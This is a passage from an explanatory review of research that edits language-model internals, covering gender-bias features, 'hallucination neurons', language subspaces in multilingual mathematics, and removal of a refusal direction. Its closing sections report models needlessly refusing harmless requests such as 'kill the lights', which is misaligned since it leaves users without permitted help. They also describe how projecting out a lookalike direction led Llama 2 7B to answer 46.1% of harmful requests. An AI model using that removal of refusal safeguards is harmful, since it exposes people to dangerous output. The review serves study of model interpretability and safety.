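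One likely reason is that the deletion upset the balance between the two answers. SHIFT's answers on Gemma-2-2B matched gender 51.6% of the time, so they had almost stopped following it. But the scores imply that the classifier correctly classified 43.7% of one group that breaks the stereotype (either male nurses or female professors) and about 99% of the other, as would happen if it now favoured one profession for everyone. Zeroing features that normally push towards one answer would cause this criterion shift, and retraining can correct it by resetting the threshold.

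### Gender information outside the removed features

An autoencoder never reproduces the activations perfectly. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that their autoencoders missed 1 to 15% of the variance. Zeroing features leaves the missed part in place, along with any gender information in it.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) kept only an eighth of each autoencoder's features and then removed the ones most involved in guessing gender. The classifier's answers still matched gender 68.2% of the time, and 68.8% after retraining. With so many features missing, the method left much of the gender information in place.

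Muhamed and colleagues also trained the full autoencoders further on text resembling the biographies, so that more features would cover the subject. Worst-group accuracy after removal was 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary autoencoders. The comparison may be unfair, because they used balanced labels to choose features and tried removing up to 200 of them, while their three scores for the ordinary autoencoders are identical to those Marks and colleagues got by choosing features by human judgement. After retraining, the gap was only half a point.

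Even a gender score near 50% shows only that this classifier's answers no longer correlate with gender. A new probe might still be able to predict gender from the activations if it were trained to do so.

### A bias that nobody planted

In ordinary use, a bias comes from the language model's own training, and the model may need the same information for legitimate purposes. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) looked for the features behind Gemma-2-9B's associations between demographic groups and names, professions and education levels. They then removed these features to test whether this could reduce the bias while leaving the model able to recognise demographics.

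Removing the features that contributed most to the model's answers reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising demographics from names. Stereotyping and recognition therefore seem to rely on partly separate features in this model. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by how strongly they correlated with the demographic group worked better, so no single method was best for every bias.

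## Suppressing neurons linked to hallucination

Language models sometimes make up facts, a behaviour researchers call hallucination. Its location in the model is unknown, unlike that of the bias Marks and colleagues planted. Several groups have therefore looked for neurons whose activity correlates with made-up answers, then tested the effect of reducing that activity.

### Choosing the neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models short-answer general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Each model answered each question ten times, with some randomness. For each model, the researchers kept 1,000 questions it got right every time and 1,000 it got wrong every time without admitting it didn't know. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" would not dilute the signal.

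They scored each neuron by its share of its layer's output. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and output vector $w_j$, its share at one token is

$$c_j = \frac{\lVert a_j w_j \rVert}{\lVert \sum_k a_k w_k \rVert}$$

Gao and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to detect hallucination from these shares. It has the same kind of penalty on its weights $\theta_j$ as CircuitLasso, $\lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|, $ so few neurons have a nonzero weight. Only the answer words of wrong responses counted as hallucination. The answer words of right responses and the other words in all responses counted as negative examples, which makes the regression less likely to select neurons that are active for any answer or any text. They call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

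These neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of a model's total. In Gemma 3 4B, they were about 35 of 348,160. On new TriviaQA questions, half of which the model had answered correctly and half incorrectly, the classifiers were right 70.1 to 83.6% of the time, depending on the model. Classifiers built from the same number of random neurons were right 56.1 to 68.4% of the time. The advantage mostly held on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist, but Llama-3.1-8B's classifier was right only 43.1% of the time on questions about nonexistent things, which is worse than guessing.

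The classifiers also worked on the models when they had only been pretrained, and instruction tuning changed the H-neurons less than most other neurons. Whatever function these neurons have therefore probably arose during pretraining.

The way Gao and colleagues chose questions limits what suppression could achieve. A model that fails a question ten times out of ten probably hasn't learned the answer, so there may be no hidden knowledge for suppression to uncover. The best realistic outcome on such questions is a response of "I don't know".

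### Turning the neurons down and up

Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by a factor between 0, which switches them off, and 3. They suspected that the neurons drive over-compliance, a tendency to give people what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety, and that made-up answers are one symptom of it. They therefore measured how often a model did each of these things:

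- accepted a false premise, such as that cats have feathers
- answered from a passage containing false information
- abandoned a right answer when the user doubted it
- gave harmful information in response to a prompt designed to get round its safety training

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four tests, though not steadily. The average slope was 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, switching the neurons off lowers compliance by about three points or less on average. Even this may overstate the effect, because two-thirds of the range from 0 to 3 is amplification, so the slopes mostly reflect how much amplifying the neurons worsens a model. Gao and colleagues report no scaling test with random neurons, so it is unclear how much of the change any similar disturbance would produce.

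The benefit here is less compliance. None of the four tests shows that a model recalls more facts correctly, and a model could improve on all of them by becoming less cooperative in general. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect sycophancy score, but it would also keep its wrong answers. On the misleading passages, the dataset's answer key counts following the passage as correct, so lower compliance there is also lower accuracy. Jin and colleagues' experiment with false statements about capitals had the same ambiguity. To rule out such a criterion shift, researchers would need matching tests with true premises, accurate passages, mistaken first answers and harmless requests.

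If Gao and colleagues are right about over-compliance, the H-neurons are a case of task conflict, because going along with a request is usually the right thing to do. The researchers acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying these neurons is not enough for effective control, and they write that a better method would have to reduce hallucination while keeping the model helpful.

The researchers measured TriviaQA accuracy with the neurons switched off, but they used that accuracy to choose the neurons. They set the penalty $\lambda$, which determines how many neurons are selected, to maximise the sum of detection accuracy and the suppressed model's TriviaQA score. If that score stayed high, it was partly because they had selected for it.

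### Predicting, causing and curing an error

A neuron predicts errors if its activity differs between wrong and right answers. It causes errors if changing its activity changes how often the model is wrong. Switching it off fixes the errors only if correct answers or "I don't know" replace the wrong answers, and the answers that were already correct stay correct.

Prediction is weak evidence for the other two. Suppose a neuron responds to unfamiliar names. Models fabricate mostly when they lack the relevant fact, so this neuron will be active before many fabrications. Switching it off can't supply the missing fact. If later layers use its output to trigger an "I don't know" response, switching it off will cause more fabrications.

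In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. But zeroing the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best distinguished them did not change the model's behaviour. Adding the direction that separated the groups' average activations made the model less likely to decline to answer. That direction was almost perpendicular to one that promotes words such as "cannot" (their cosine was −0.06, where 0 is exactly perpendicular).

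Galeone and colleagues did reduce fabrication with another direction, which they built by subtracting the output vectors of confident opening words like "The" from those of cautious ones like "Unfortunately". Adding it cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40% on 100 invented items, and the model still answered all 50 real questions. The direction makes the model more willing to express doubt, which is a separate behaviour from refusing harmful requests. When the same model wrote data in the JSON format, they could use a single direction both to predict whether it would add unwanted formatting marks and, by adding the direction, to stop it from doing so.

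Even if amplifying a neuron causes errors, suppressing it won't necessarily correct the model's wrong answers. Tripling a neuron's activity may break an answer simply because the later layers never received such a large value in training. And if a neuron does push the model to guess, removing it won't supply the fact the model lacks.

### Whether suppression makes answers more accurate

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, measured wrong answers directly. They chose H-neurons separately for six subjects, including general knowledge, law, finance and computer code, and scaled the neurons' activity in three models on 200 held-out questions per subject. Switching the neurons off changed the share of wrong answers by +0.0019 (p = 0.316), or about seven more mistakes in 3,600 answers. Tripling their activity had no larger effect, and scaling random neurons made practically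 no difference.

They conclude that H-neurons indicate hallucination but can't be used to control it, at least in such small numbers. Other neurons may compensate, as later attention heads did when Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2's name mover heads. The result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured compliance.

The markers were also specific to a subject. Vaddi and Vaddi measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over five models, classifiers scored 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on a different subject. One trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually ranked right answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

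They take this as evidence that hallucination has different mechanisms in different subjects. But many of their tasks offer a fixed choice, such as whether code is vulnerable or whether an act is wrong, and people don't usually call a wrong answer to such a question a made-up fact. A classifier could learn that the model's "yes" is usually wrong in one dataset and then fail on another where "yes" is usually right.

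Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found that suppression lowered accuracy slightly. They selected nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B using TriviaQA and seven in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, using biomedical questions. They then tested each model on 500 held-out questions with five random seeds. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model and test | Intact | Chosen neurons off | Random neurons off | Chosen neurons doubled |
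|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 50.4 | 46.7 |

Switching off the chosen neurons lowered Gemma's score by 2.4 points, and switching off equally many random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 1.4. So only 1.0 point of the drop, or five questions in 500, is specific to the chosen neurons. Cavus and colleagues report that the drop is statistically significant and that random neurons don't reproduce it, but their significance test compares the suppressed model with the intact one. They give neither a test nor a margin of error for the comparison that matters, between the chosen neurons and the random ones.

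In the MedGemma row, switching off random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the change from switching off the chosen ones, so the effect specific to the chosen neurons could be noise. In both models, accuracy also fell both when the chosen neurons were switched off and when they were doubled. If these neurons were causing wrong answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy.

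Two details of the method could also explain a real drop in accuracy. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, while Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, which could include some that are more active when the model is right. Cavus and colleagues also counted an explicit refusal to answer as a mistake. If suppression made Gemma say "I don't know" instead of guessing, its accuracy would fall because it would make fewer lucky guesses, even though it had become more honest.

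Neither re-test separates wrong answers from admissions of ignorance after suppression, so neither measures whether the model admits ignorance instead of answering wrongly, which is the benefit that Gao and colleagues' account makes most likely. But both are evidence against the idea that switching off H-neurons makes a model answer more questions correctly.

### Neurons with close substitutes

Cavus and colleagues also questioned whether the selection had found the particular neurons responsible, because of the penalty in the regression. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. The penalty is $|1| + |0| = 1$ if one neuron gets all the weight, and $|0.5| + |0.5| = 1$ if the weight is split evenly. Since the penalty is the same either way, small accidents in the data can determine which of two nearly identical neurons is selected.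 A penalty on squared weights favours the even split, which reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.5.

They propose five diagnostics, with thresholds that they describe as rules of thumb:

| Diagnostic | Cause for concern | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Does a chosen neuron's activity correlate above 0.7 with that of an unchosen one? | More than about 30% do | 19 of 22 do |
| Does the selection survive resampling of the training data? | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
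| Does a squared penalty rank the same neurons highest? | Fewer than 50% in common | 0 to 25% |
| Does suppressing them do more than suppressing random neurons? | No difference | 1.0 point |
| Do other datasets or models lead to the same neurons? | Overlap near zero | Mixed |

The overlap in the second row is the number of neurons two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. For TriviaQA it is 0.47, which means two selections of ten neurons would share about six. Vaddi and Vaddi got almost the same average, 0.467, when they retrained their classifiers with different random seeds.

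In the last row, four neurons were selected for both TriviaQA and the biomedical questions, far more than chance would give, but none was selected for all three datasets. Three of the neurons selected for TriviaQA in Gemma were also selected for the biomedical questions in MedGemma. So the selection picks up a real pattern, but most of the neurons it returns could have been different ones.

Suppression plausibly does little because close substitutes for the chosen neurons stay active. The correlations can't establish this, because two neurons may rise and fall together while adding different vectors to the residual stream, so one could matter even if the other doesn't. Cavus and colleagues suggest suppressing neurons that correlate with the chosen ones as a stronger control, but they have not yet done it.

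Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) found the same redundancy more directly in *NeuroActiSep*, where they predicted from the end of the prompt whether a model's coming answer would be false. With a few thousand neurons, random sets did slightly better than selected ones in all three models they tested on the data used for selection. On TriviaQA, selected neurons beat random ones from the same layers at every size from 4 to 256 neurons, and the lead was largest at the smallest sizes. Gao and colleagues compared very small sets, which explains how they could find a clear advantage over random neurons even if the signal is widespread. Derogar Odolou and colleagues did not switch any neurons off.

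Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested the detection and control of hallucination in four models answering medical questions. Probes detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86, and probes on 500 random neurons did almost as well. Steering the selected neurons changed the models' output by 0.012 on the paper's measure, against 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. None of the 16 comparisons between targeted steering and controls was significant, though several used fewer than 50 wrong answers.

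The contrast between good detection and poor control is probably smaller than it looks. The overall scores seem to pool four sets of questions on which the models' error rates differ widely. Meditron-7B, for example, got 74% of one set wrong and 5% of another, so a probe could do well just by recognising which set a question came from. Within the two sets of medical exam questions, which make up most of the data, Meditron's AUROC was only 0.58 and 0.61. Llama-3.1-8B's was 0.79 and 0.86, so the contrast is more convincing for that model. Vankadaru and colleagues also steered only one layer at a time, so we don't know whether steering many layers at once would work.

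### Fabricated citations

The most favourable evidence for suppression comes from citations. Each part of a reference can be checked separately, and a model may get the title right but invent the authors. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected 108,000 references that nine models had written from memory on computer science topics, and found that author names were wrong most often.

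In Qwen2.5-32B they looked for neurons linked to errors in each field of a reference. They guarded against unstable selection by repeating the regression on 20 random halves of the data, with a penalty that combines absolute and squared weights, and keeping only neurons that it chose more than 60% of the time. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed. They then switched off each field's neurons and had the model write new references. These are the percentages of references with the given field correct:

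| Field | Neurons | Intact | Field's neurons off | Random neurons off | Field's neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Journal or conference | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI (a permanent identifier) | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Chen and colleagues say that suppression improves performance across fields. Compared with the intact model, it noticeably raised only two of the five scores, titles and authors, by just over six points each. Each condition had about 100 references, so by the cautious check used earlier for attention heads, each gain has a standard error of nearly six points and can't be distinguished from chance.

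Suppressing the neurons linked to hallucination scored 22.9 points higher on titles than suppressing random neurons, but most of that lead comes from the damage the random suppression did. Switching off at most a few hundred of 1.77 million neurons at random lowered performance on titles by 16.4 points, which is hard to explain when Vaddi and Vaddi's random control had practically no effect. The statistical test for this comparison gave p = 0.062. It treats the five fields as the data and drops the one that was tied. With four fields left, the lowest value it can give is $1/2^4$, or 0.0625, so it could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the effect was.

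The amplification results are the strongest evidence that these neurons can cause errors, since accuracy fell in all five targeted fields. But accuracy also fell in fields that weren't targeted. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold reduced the share of correct authors to zero and of correct DOIs to 2.4%, as we would expect if the model could no longer produce real references at all. Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

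The fields also did not respond mainly to their own neurons. Switching off the title neurons raised accuracy on years by 6.0 points, while switching off the year neurons lowered it by 2.0. Quadrupling the activity of the DOI neurons, which should have reduced accuracy, raised the share of correct authors to 23.7%, the same as switching off the author neurons. Because opposite interventions on different neurons produced the same improvement, chance is a likely explanation.

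A larger sample would settle whether the gains on titles and authors are real, but it wouldn't show that the model recalls citations better. The model chooses which papers to cite, so its accuracy can rise because it cites more famous ones. Asking it who wrote each paper on a fixed list and when, with the neurons active and then suppressed, would rule out that explanation.

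## Removing language information to improve multilingual mathematics

Language models usually solve more mathematics problems in English than in Swahili or Telugu, although the mathematics is the same. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that this is because activity specific to the input language interferes with reasoning that all languages share in the model's middle layers. Removing that activity from the middle layers should therefore improve the model's mathematics in those languages, as long as the edit restores it near the output, where the model needs it to write in the right language. This would be a case of suppressed knowledge, because the model could already do the mathematics. The idea comes partly from neuroscientists' finding that the brain's language areas are largely inactive while people reason.

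### Suppressing and restoring the language directions

Zhao and colleagues took 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, in English and in machine translations into ten other languages. In each layer, they averaged the residual stream at the last token of every problem by language, which gave eleven vectors. They separated what these averages have in common from how they differ, and used the decomposition behind LASER to find the main directions of difference. Eleven averages can differ along at most ten directions, just as three points always lie in a plane. These directions make up the language subspace.

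If the columns of a matrix $U$ are these directions, each of length 1 and all perpendicular, the edit is

$$h' = h - \lambda\, U U^\top h$$

Here $U U^\top h$ is the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes that part, 0.3 shrinks it by 30%, and −0.3 enlarges it by 30%. Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.4 in the middle layers and from −0.4 to 0 in the upper layers, so their main experiments never removed more than 40% of that part. They edited only the activations of the prompt tokens, not those of the response.

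### The reported gains

The main test was MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in the same eleven languages. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points in all ten models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 69.82% to 70.76%. Language fidelity, the share of responses in the language of the problem, also rose, from 79.75% to 84.44%.

Qwen2.5-7B's gain is 26 more right answers out of 2,750, or two or three per language. Zhao and colleagues chose the strengths with a grid search for the best results and mention no held-out set. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) report that the code Zhao's team released picks a separate pair of strengths for each language, using a score that gives accuracy twice the weight of fidelity. They caution that this may not be the version behind the published numbers. If each pair of strengths changed the outcome on ten of a language's 250 problems,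 with gains and losses equally likely, the number of right answers would typically rise or fall by about three. The best of several pairs could therefore easily gain two or three by luck.

Zhao and colleagues varied the strength of the edit. Accuracy tended to rise as they removed more of the language component and to fall when they amplified it, a pattern that is harder to attribute to luck. But stronger removal also made the models answer in English. With QwQ-32B, accuracy on Thai problems rose by more than ten points, while the share of answers in Thai fell from about 90% to below 40%.

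In a smaller model, the edit scored 59.0% and fine-tuning on worked solutions scored 49.1%. This comparison is doubtful because the fine-tuned model's scores in all eleven languages are multiples of ten, which would be very strange for a test of 250 questions.

The gains were mostly larger on tests with fixed choices. On XWinograd, where a model picks one of two options to complete a sentence, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 68.1% to 74.0%. Its English score rose by five points, although English should suffer least from interference.

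Strengthening language information can also raise scores of this kind. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, Wang and Koehn (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to strengthen Gemma 3 12B's representation of the question's language. Accuracy on XCOPA, a two-choice test about causes and effects, rose from 54.5% to 65.8% over nine languages. This gain is little evidence about whether language information interferes with reasoning, because of where they made the edit. For each language, they added one fixed vector after the last layer, at the position where the model answers "A" or "B". The vector can only shift the balance between the two letters by the same amount on every question, so the whole gain is a criterion shift. On MGSM, where the model has to work out a number, the average gain was much smaller. Zhao and colleagues' edit acts earlier in the model, so this argument doesn't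 apply to it directly, but a bias towards one option could have affected their two-choice scores too.

### Whether the projection removes the language

Punglia and colleagues tested how much of a model's information about language the subspace contains. They rebuilt it for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. They also built a second version by subtracting the average of a problem's eleven translations from each translation before finding the main directions. This version can have more than ten directions.

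Translating a problem changes its activation vector, and Punglia and colleagues measured how much of that change lies within the subspace spanned by Zhao and colleagues' ten language directions. At the middle layer where the share was lowest, it ranged from 24.0 to 44.8% on MGSM, depending on the model. For comparison, Punglia and colleagues also found the ten directions along which activations vary most, without using information about language. In two of the four models, these captured slightly more of the change than the language directions did.

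They then removed the subspace completely, with $\lambda = 1$, and used probes to identify the language from what was left. A frozen probe learns from unedited activations and then classifies edited ones. A retrained probe learns from edited activations too. Suppose the language affects two coordinates of an activation and a probe uses only the first. Deleting the first coordinate makes the frozen probe fail, but a retrained probe can use the second.

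Removing ten directions from a middle layer reduced the frozen probe's accuracy from 100% to between 24.3% and 35.7% in three models. In the fourth, it was still 94.6%. Guessing would give about 9%. The retrained probe was right more than 99.7% of the time in every condition, including some with 100 directions removed, so the models' activations still clearly indicated the language.

The frozen probe also fails when some other directions are removed. Its accuracy stayed at 100% when ten random directions were removed, but fell sharply in the same three models when the ten directions along which activations vary most were removed.

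The retrained probe may have succeeded partly because the dataset changed. Removing all ten of Zhao and colleagues' directions makes the eleven language averages identical on the MATH problems used to find those directions, so a linear probe should struggle to tell the languages apart there. The probes classified MGSM problems, where the averages may differ. However, MGSM is also where the edit was supposed to improve reasoning. And at the strengths Zhao and colleagues used, the edit destroys no information even in theory, since a probe can compensate for a 30% reduction by giving the reduced component more weight.

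This evidence rules out the simpler explanation that a model reasons better because its middle layers no longer carry information about the question's language. It doesn't refute the interference hypothesis, because weakening a distracting signal could help even if the signal remained detectable.

### Right answers in another language

Punglia and colleagues next tried 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5-7B. They varied how they found the directions, how many they used, how they removed them and how strongly. The standard dose was a $\lambda$ of 0.3 in layers 10 to 19 and −0.3 in layers 20 to 27, the same for every language. Besides accuracy and fidelity, they measured joint accuracy, the share of responses that are both correct and in the language of the problem. These are the results for the intact model and two of the edits, in per cent:

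| Edit | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten directions, half the standard dose | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| One direction, standard dose | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

Editing ten directions gave the highest accuracy of the 37 edits. Out of 2,750 responses, it produced 81 more correct answers than the intact model. But correct answers in the requested language fell by 242, while correct answers in other languages rose from 5 to 328.

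Some of the newly correct answers may be a measurement artefact of the 512-token limit on responses. The intact model reached this limit on 78.8% of Telugu problems and 36.8% of Bengali ones. Text in these scripts often takes more tokens than English, so switching to English could let a model finish more answers before reaching the limit.

The edit to a single direction looks more useful. It raised joint accuracy by 1.60 points, or 44 responses, and hardly changed the language of the answers. However, only 3 of the 37 versions beat the intact model on joint accuracy, and Punglia and colleagues picked the best one using the same problems they used to report its score. They say the gain needs to be confirmed on held-out problems.

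Punglia and colleagues also say that their results don't overturn the gains in the original paper, because the protocols differ. Zhao and colleagues tuned the strengths for each language and reported that accuracy and fidelity rose together, whereas Punglia and colleagues used the same procedure for every language. Intact Qwen2.5-7B also answered in the language of the problem 79.75% of the time in the original tests and 99.82% of the time in the later ones, so restoring the language component near the output had almost no room to improve fidelity in the later tests.

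### Changing only the prompt

If accuracy rises because the model moves towards English, a prompt should be able to produce the same rise without editing the activations. Punglia and colleagues tested this with prompts that contained eight worked examples, a problem and a cue for the answer. They left the problem in its original language and replaced the examples and the cue with English or Chinese versions.

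Each cell below gives the change in accuracy, then the change in fidelity, in percentage points. Zhao and colleagues reported the figures for the edit, which are averages over eleven languages. The other figures cover the nine languages besides English and Chinese.

| Model | Zhao and colleagues' edit | English examples and cue | Chinese examples and cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.94 / +4.69 | +1.78 / −64.71 | +3.42 / −95.45 |
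| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | +1.27 / +0.03 | +1.87 / −80.44 | −1.73 / −77.33 |
| R1-Distill-7B | +2.40 / +1.20 | +1.07 / −22.49 | +2.58 / −31.09 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | +1.52 / +0.08 | +6.53 / −76.76 | −0.27 / −72.76 |

English examples raised accuracy in all four models, and in three of them they raised it more than the edit did. Chinese examples raised it in only two. Joint accuracy fell in every case. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell by 40.5 points with English examples and 58.2 with Chinese ones.

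Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, instead pushed models towards the user's language by starting their reasoning with a sentence in that language. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, this raised the share of R1-Distill-7B's reasoning in the requested language from 48.5% to 90.7%, but accuracy fell from 17.4% to 8.3%. On the easier MGSM problems, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. Models like these seem to do mathematics better in English, so a change that lets them use more English can raise their scores.

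Adding a request to answer in the original language can undo most of the loss of fidelity caused by the English examples. When Punglia and colleagues added one to the English examples for GLM-Z1, accuracy was 74.62%, compared with 70.76% for the ordinary prompt, and fidelity was 97.02%, compared with 94.53%. In a second run, however, joint accuracy was lower with the English examples and the request (72.04%) than with the ordinary prompt (73.78%), so there is little sign of a net gain.

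The prompt control shows that accuracy can rise this much without any edit to the activations. It doesn't show that the edit works in the same way, and the fidelity figures that Zhao and colleagues report suggest that theirs may not. However, the edit that reached 65.75% also changed the language of the answers. The gain is real if only the final number matters, but a student who wants a solution explained in Thai may be worse off. The edit partly replaced the task of solving a problem in the requested language with the easier task of solving it in any language. The higher score therefore doesn't confirm that language-specific activity had been interfering with shared reasoning, since a model that had only switched to English could score just as well.

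### Understanding the question

The test itself also causes some of the gap between languages that the edit was meant to close. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found that MGSM contains mistranslated problems and that a common scoring program misreads numbers written in the French or German style. GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English, but only 1.2 points lower after they corrected both. Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali rose from 45.2% to 91.2%, mainly because the original program couldn't read Bengali numerals. With such a program, an edit that moves a model towards English can raise its score by changing how it writes numbers. Punglia and colleagues converted numerals before scoring, which guards against part of this problem.

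Weaker models do perform worse in some languages, but this may be because they fail to understand the question. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, inserted a correct English translation of the problem at the start of the model's reasoning. On a set of easy mathematics problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Swahili from 29.3% to 88.0%. The model already did most of its reasoning in English, so the translation helped by supplying the question's meaning. Across ten languages and five models, the quality of a model's translations from a language into English correlated at 0.951 with its reasoning performance on questions in that language, relative to its best language.

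Punglia and colleagues found something similar. Accuracy rose by 14 to 33 points when they translated the problem into English along with the examples and the cue, but by only 1 to 7 points when they left the problem in its original language. Weakening a few directions can't supply the meaning of a word the model doesn't know. In the original experiment, the edit raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in Swahili from 16.8% to 20.0%, still far below its 92.8% accuracy in English.

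## Removing a refusal direction to stop needless refusals

A needless refusal looks like a better target for removal than a failure to understand a question in Swahili, which weakening a few directions couldn't fix. The model can usually answer the question it refuses. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the models then also refuse some harmless ones that resemble them. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, because the request contains the word "kill". In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report that Llama 2 7B refused to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room, on the grounds that it should not encourage violence.

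Needless refusals look like a learned bias. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the refusals in safety-training data into stock statements, such as "I can't help with that", and the reasons given for refusing. Training on the stock statements made models more likely to rely on superficial cues, while training on the reasons alone reduced needless refusals with little loss of safety. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that the closer a harmless request is in meaning to cues taken from harmful requests, the more likely models are to refuse it.

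### Separating needless refusals from proper ones

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction has a strong influence on whether a chat model refuses. It is the difference in average activations described earlier:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing refusal altogether makes a model less safe, because it then answers requests it should decline. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a direction specific to needless refusals. They took 128 harmless prompts that look harmful and that the model tended to refuse, called lookalikes here, and computed

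$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{lookalike}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

With $w$ projected out, Llama 2 7B answered 100% of the lookalikes in one test set, up from 14.8%, but it also answered 46.1% of harmful requests, up from 2.3%.

This happened because lookalikes set off some of the same activity as harmful prompts. Subtracting the harmless average leaves that shared activity in $w$, so projecting out $w$ also removes part of the signal behind proper refusals. Suppose $r$ points along $(1, 0)$ and $w$ along $(0.6, 0.8)$. If a harmful prompt produces the activation $(10, 0)$, projecting out $w$ changes it to $(6.4, -4.8)$. The refusal signal, measured along $r$, falls by more than a third, from 10 to 6.4.

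Wang and colleagues' solution was to make $w$ perpendicular to $r$ before using it. If $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, the adjusted vector is

$$w' = w - (\hat{r} \cdot w)\,\hat{r}$$

In the example, $w'$ points along $(0, 1)$, and projecting it out leaves $(10, 0)$ unchanged. In Llama 2 7B, removing $w'$ instead of $w$ kept the share of harmful requests answered at 3.1%, but the model answered only 65.6% of the lookalikes instead of all of them. Some lookalikes evidently trigger the same signal that makes the model refuse harmful prompts, which the adjustment leaves in place.

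### What changed in five models

The table gives the percentage of prompts each model answered before and after removing $w'$. JailbreakBench contains harmful requests, and the next three tests contain harmless lookalikes. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | JailbreakBench | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest (hard subset) | OKTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.0 → 5.0 | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 61.0 → 66.0 | 52.9 → 52.1 |
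| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 → 6.0 | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 96.0 → 95.0 | 66.9 → 66.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.0 → 5.0 | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 59.0 → 65.0 | 47.6 → 47.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.0 → 4.0 | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 67.0 → 68.0 | 53.6 → 53.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.0 → 5.0 | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 67.0 → 66.0 | 63.8 → 63.4 |

General ability hardly changed. MMLU accuracy fell in all five models, but by less than a percentage point. The safety tests were too small to distinguish a slight loss of safety from chance. On JailbreakBench's 100 requests, three models each answered two more after the edit. On another set of 128 harmful requests, the share that Llama 2 7B answered rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, but the share fell for two other models.

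The edit made Llama 2 7B less ready to refuse and also better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless lookalikes. The share it answered rose from 2.3% to 3.1% for harmful requests and from 14.8% to 65.6% for lookalikes. If refusing a harmful request counts as a hit and refusing a lookalike counts as a false alarm, $d'$, which measures how well the model separates the two, rose from 0.95 to 2.27. A change only in its readiness to refuse would have left $d'$ the same. The harmful prompts and the lookalikes came from different collections, which could make them easy to tell apart. But XSTest also has unsafe prompts written to contrast with its safe ones, and human raters found that the edited model answered none of the unsafe prompts and 85.2% of the safe ones.

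The benefit was smaller on prompts unlike the ones that produced the vector. Those came from OR-Bench-Hard, where the share of lookalikes answered rose by 13 to 51 points. On OKTest, the change ranged from a fall of one point to a rise of six. (The XSTest result for Llama 2 7B is uncertain. The paper gives it as 42.4% in one place and 57.6% in another, and since these add up to 100%, one of them is probably the share refused.)

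### Whether one direction covers every needless refusal

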